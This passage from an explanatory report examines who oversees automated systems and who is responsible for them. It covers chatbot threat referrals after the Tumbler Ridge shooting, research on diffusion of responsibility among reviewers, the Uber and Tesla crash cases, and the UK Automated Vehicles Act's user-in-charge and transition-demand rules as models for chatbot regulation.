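Reviewers would have to read many more private conversations to apply a lower threshold carefully. Most of the users in those conversations would have done nothing wrong, and few would know that a stranger had read what they wrote.

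People who fear a report may also stop confiding. Therapists raised this objection to the *Tarasoff* ruling, and there is some evidence for it. In *Doing Their Duty*, Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Other differences between the states could explain part of the result. Less may also be lost when a chatbot user goes silent, because a chatbot does not treat anyone as a therapist does.

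Van Rootselaar's behaviour is a small piece of evidence that a company that becomes stricter can lose the users it most needs to watch. According to OpenAI, she complained about a newer version of ChatGPT after several cautious replies and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. However, a rival with no record of such users' past conversations may be no safer for anyone.

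These objections are stronger against automatic reports to the police than against having an experienced person look at more cases. OpenAI could keep a high bar for sending officers to someone's home and a lower one for asking a threat-assessment specialist to follow the case, watch for new accounts and decide again a month later. A specialist police unit could also compare a report with its own records before sending anyone. OpenAI knew what Van Rootselaar had typed but little about her life. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Someone who knew about both the chats and the simulation would have been better placed to judge than either company.

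OpenAI handles users who are a danger to themselves differently, and may alert a parent or a chosen contact. Such an alert is riskier when the user might harm others, because the relative who receives it could be a target. Two of the people who died in this case were members of the shooter's family.

### When several people share the check

A dozen employees discussing one account sounds safer than a single employee deciding alone. Research on shared responsibility gives reasons to doubt this.

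In John Darley and Bibb Latané's classic 1968 experiment, participants talking over an intercom heard another person apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Psychologists call this effect diffusion of responsibility, where each person feels less obliged to act because others could.

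Something similar happens in routine checking, where psychologists call it social loafing. In *Sequential Human Redundancy*, Dietlind Helene Cymek and Dietrich Manzey (2022) studied double checks, in which a second person inspects what a first has already checked. Second checkers reduced their effort as they learned that the first checker was reliable. This is understandable, but it makes the second check less likely to catch the rare errors it is meant to catch.

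Working with a machine can have the same effect. For *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek and two colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. Both groups searched about the same share of each board and spent about the same time on it. But late in the task, those working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2. The people working after the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention, so a company could not detect the problem by timing its reviewers.

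The loss can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers would catch 80% of dangerous accounts when working alone. If they kept up that standard as a pair and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96%. If each relaxed and caught only 55%, together they would catch about 80%, roughly the same as one reviewer working alone.

That calculation assumes that either reviewer can report an account alone. If a reviewer must first persuade a manager, both have to recognise the danger. If each recognises it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are again independent, only 64% of the dangerous accounts would reach the police. The manager's veto is useful because it would also remove many false reports, but it doesn't provide a second chance to catch dangerous accounts that the reviewer missed.

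The hiring example from Gaube and colleagues has the same weakness. Neither of the two designated overseers was clearly responsible, so each could leave a problem to the other. At OpenAI, a written list of everyone's role would have had to state whether the investigators or the managers decided on a referral, and who could appeal that decision.

Diffusion of responsibility does not fully explain Tumbler Ridge. People in the seizure experiment kept quiet, but some of OpenAI's employees spoke up and, according to the Journal, asked for the right thing. They may have felt they had done their part once they told their managers, and the ban may have made the case feel closed. Both explanations are speculation without the internal messages.

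Still, the remedies for both problems overlap. A company can name one person to decide on each referral and another to take over when that person is away. Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see anyone else's. The company can require a manager who rejects a recommendation to write down why and to look at the case again by a fixed date. It could also let a trained investigator contact the police without approval when lives may be at risk, and accept that some of those calls will be mistakes.

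## Self-driving cars and the law on who is in charge

Traffic law assumes that someone is driving, so the police and courts usually know whom to hold responsible for a crash. Self-driving cars undermine that assumption, and legislators have done more to specify which human is responsible for them than for chatbots. Two fatal crashes in the United States show how courts have dealt with drivers who were supposed to be watching. A British law passed in 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a journey begins.

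### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and a 44-year-old operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had to do the following while the software was driving:

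- watch the road and the software's performance
- keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake
- take control in an emergency
- record unusual events on a tablet.

Her assignment to oversee an AI system was clearer than most in any field. She had completed three weeks of training, which included practice with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians crossing the road, and had travelled the route 73 times with the software driving.

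But she had put her phone in the centre console, where it streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the console 34% of the time, or almost 11 minutes out of 31.5. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
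| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded its record of an object's movements whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

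Uber programmed a one-second delay in braking so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the software gave her no warning during that second. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

An attentive operator would probably still have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimates that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react.

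### What Uber had decided beforehand

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Its criticism of Uber mostly concerns decisions that the company made well before that night:

- Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to test more cars.
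- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, usually after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.
- Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the event and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
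- The company had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

The second operator might have made the most difference. Two people who share responsibility for a check can each pay less attention, but it is hard to watch a television show for 39 minutes beside a colleague whose job is to take notes on the drive.

The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

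In March 2019, prosecutors in Arizona said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December on a much smaller scale, with two operators in each car and a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away. It sold the self-driving unit in 2020.

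### Was the operator a "moral crumple zone"?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, despite having had only limited control over what happened and sharing responsibility with others. Unlike the car's crumple zone, the human one protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in a passage quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

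An Observer column, reposted as Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term "moral crumple zone" to Uber's operator, staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft. The criminal case in Tempe fits the term because prosecutors charged the operator, who was nearest to the crash, but charged nobody for removing the second operator or switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

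Uber paid the operator to watch the road, trained her to do it and forbade her to use her phone. She could have braked at any time, so she was not a bystander blamed for a machine she couldn't influence. She would have seen Herzberg if she had looked. By the standards of Sterz and colleagues, she had the power to prevent the crash and could easily have had the knowledge she needed to do so. She also chose to start the show that distracted her.

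That reply justifies holding her responsible but does not clear Uber. The NTSB found that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that Uber had not taken effective measures against inattention. A more careful operator might have saved Herzberg. But with hundreds of operators driving the same loops, Uber could expect that one of them would eventually look away at the wrong moment, and it was in a much better position than any operator to prepare for that.

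Elish's term therefore describes the operator's punishment better than her control over the car. It would fit both if the operator had been watching the road, missed Herzberg in the dark and then been blamed for not responding to an alert that lasted a fifth of a second.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Ordinary drivers are less prepared than Uber's operator was. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

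The victims' side settled with McGee and sued Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

| Tesla must pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
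| Total | About $243 million |

The figures come from CBT News, a publication for car dealers. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company, make up more than four-fifths of Tesla's bill. If an appeal court removed them, Tesla would owe about $43 million.

Tesla's marketing had suggested that the driver had little to do. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a pretrial ruling mentions a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. A company that advertises a car this way should expect that drivers may stop watching the road, although McGee still knew, or should have known, that he had to look where he was going.

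Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July business groups filed briefs supporting it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August.

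The jury's decision to divide fault between driver and maker is more realistic than blaming only one of them, and it may help courts decide whether terms of use can put all the blame on chatbot users. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash. When McGee switched Autopilot on, he could not have known what share of the responsibility he was accepting.

### What the British law requires of the car

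The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out that responsibility in advance. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and conditions it is intended for.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car and McGee's Tesla would not qualify, because their safety depended on a person who was ready to intervene at any moment. The Act avoids the problem of inattentive overseers by excluding cars that need an overseer from its definition of self-driving.

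The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, responsible for keeping it up to standard. The entity must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction.

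### The user-in-charge

Some self-driving features need a person in the car who can take over. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), calls this person the "user-in-charge". A user-in-charge is someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature is on.

The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light or kills a pedestrian, prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driving seat with dangerous driving. The immunity also covers the moments after a handover if the car created a situation that a careful and competent driver could not have escaped.

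In other respects the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), they must:

- hold a valid licence
- be within the legal limits for alcohol and drugs
- stay awake and in the driving seat
- be able to take over when the car asks.

The person in charge of a self-driving car does not have to watch the road while the car is driving itself. They can use the car's built-in screen, though not a mobile phone. They remain responsible for tolls, for the car's condition, and for where it is parked if they leave it there. Someone who turns on the self-driving feature when the car is obviously dangerous, for example because a tyre is badly damaged, can go to prison.

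The law requires a user-in-charge to be available but not to monitor the software, so this person is not an overseer as Gaube and colleagues use the term.

### The transition demand

When the car needs the person to drive, it issues a "transition demand". The person then has a set time, the transition period, in which to take control. Government rules must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

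- any legal user-in-charge can notice the demand, including one with a disability
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over
- the car keeps driving safely and legally until the period ends
- the car gives another alert at the end
- the car deals safely with a person who does not respond.

The Act does not specify how many seconds a driver must be given to take back control. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* notes that the government has raised the idea of a minimum interval. An international regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 300 metres in that time. Ten seconds may be enough to grasp the wheel, but someone who has been watching a film also has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

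Once the period ends, the user-in-charge loses the immunity, even if they have not taken control. They regain it only if the car fails to deal safely with their lack of response and this causes an offence.

### One journey under the Act

Suppose a commuter has an authorised car that can drive itself on motorways. Its transition period is 30 seconds, a figure invented for this example.

| Time | What happens | Who is responsible? |
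|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The commuter drives from home to the motorway | The commuter, as an ordinary driver |
| 08:12 | The commuter turns on the self-driving feature | The company for how the car drives, and the commuter for being fit to take over |
| 08:19 | The car breaks a temporary speed limit while the commuter watches a film on the built-in screen | The company |
| 08:24 | The commuter picks up a phone and writes a message | The commuter, because the ban on phones still applies |
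| 08:31:00 | The car approaches roadworks and issues a transition demand. The screen goes blank | The company, because the car must still drive safely |
| 08:31:30 | The period ends. The car gives another alert, but the commuter has not taken over | The commuter, from this moment |
| 08:31:45 | The car slows down and stops | The commuter, unless the car fails to stop safely |
| 08:33 | The commuter takes control and drives on | The commuter, as an ordinary driver |

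"The company" means the authorised self-driving entity, which answers to the regulator. The immunity covers criminal offences and traffic penalties but not compensation. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer must generally pay victims first when the car causes an accident while driving itself.

The riskiest moment for the commuter is 08:31:30. If the car hits a road worker at 08:31:32, a court will need to know whether the period had ended and whether the car was responding safely. A commuter who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. The best evidence will probably be in the car's records, which the company may hold. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share information, and the government should make sure that an accused driver can get it. Otherwise the user-in-charge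 could still become a moral crumple zone, though for a much shorter part of the journey than a Tesla driver would.

### Journeys with nobody in charge

A driverless taxi may carry a child, a drunk adult or nobody at all, so it cannot rely on a passenger to take over. The Act provides for a "licensed no-user-in-charge operator" for such journeys. The "operator" here is a person or body, in practice probably a company, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

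Anyone who uses a vehicle with no driver, or lets someone else do so, commits an offence unless an authorised feature is on throughout the journey and a licensed operator oversees it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

Under the Act, a licensed operator "oversees" a journey if the licensing rules apply to the operator for that journey, so the definition does not itself require a person to watch. The government still has to write those rules, which could require control rooms, staffing levels or response times. Until it does, a passenger cannot tell from the word "overseen" whether anyone would notice if they collapsed.

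*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) reports that the committee heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency. Either can happen while the car is driving well, so the people overseeing the journey would need to know about the passenger as well as the traffic.

### How much of the Act is working

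The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The minister responsible, Lightwood, opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June and plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The full system should be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

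Nobody in Britain is yet a user-in-charge, and no court has tested the immunity. Companies are already testing vehicles in London, and the government launched a pilot programme in May 2026, as Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* reports. Driverless passenger services in London need a government permit, which requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

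### Could similar rules work for chatbots?

The Act covers only road vehicles, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. Three of its ideas seem useful.

#### A stated handover

Grow Therapy's software alerts therapists to suicidal messages, but the company's documents set no deadline for opening the alerts. A rule modelled on the transition demand could give the therapist an hour to accept the alert and keep the company responsible until then. The company would also need a plan for therapists who do not respond, such as a clinician on call.

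The rule should follow the Act, except that responsibility should pass to an off-duty therapist only when they accept the alert. It is reasonable to hold a user-in-charge responsible when the time runs out because they have agreed to stay awake in the driving seat, but a therapist who is asleep at midnight has made no similar agreement.

#### Immunity before the handover

Illinois makes therapists fully responsible for the output of any AI they use, and under OpenAI's terms, users rely on ChatGPT at their own risk. Under a rule like the British one, neither therapists nor users would take the blame for a failure that the AI company had not asked them to prevent. Since chatbot users rarely face criminal charges over what a chatbot says, the rule would have to limit what companies can argue in civil lawsuits.

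A user-in-charge can lose the immunity if they deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, or knew that someone else had, and the feature is on outside its authorised conditions as a result. Careless use alone does not trigger this exception. OpenAI claims that Adam Raine bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards. Under a similar rule, a court would have to decide whether he deliberately defeated them or only kept typing until they failed. Even deliberate interference should count for less when the user is a child in crisis.

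#### A licensed body when the user cannot be in charge

When a patient uses a therapy chatbot at home, the EU AI Act does not clearly require anyone to assign an overseer. Licensing could fill this gap by making one company, the operator, responsible for detecting and responding to danger. The regulator could withdraw the licence if the company failed. To protect patients who write late at night, the licence would have to specify how quickly a person must respond. Otherwise the company could comply with an automated monitor and a hotline number.

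#### Where the comparison breaks down

Other parts of the Act would be much harder to copy. A car's software can use a map to detect when the car is leaving the motorway, but a conversation has no such boundary. Raine began by asking ChatGPT about schoolwork. A company licensed to offer homework help would need software to detect when a conversation had become something else, and automated monitors sometimes get such judgments wrong.

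The law can also require a user-in-charge to be sober, awake and qualified. That requirement would make no sense for people who turn to a mental health chatbot because they are unwell. A driver who takes the wheel already knows how to drive, and a patient who switches off an insulin pump's automation can return to manual dosing, but someone who closes a chatbot still has the problem that led them to open it and, even if they are well, may not know how to manage it without help.

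A self-driving car that gets no response to an alert can usually slow down and stop, although stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. A chatbot has no equally clear safe state, so a regulator that required it to "deal safely" with an unanswered alert would first have to decide what that means.
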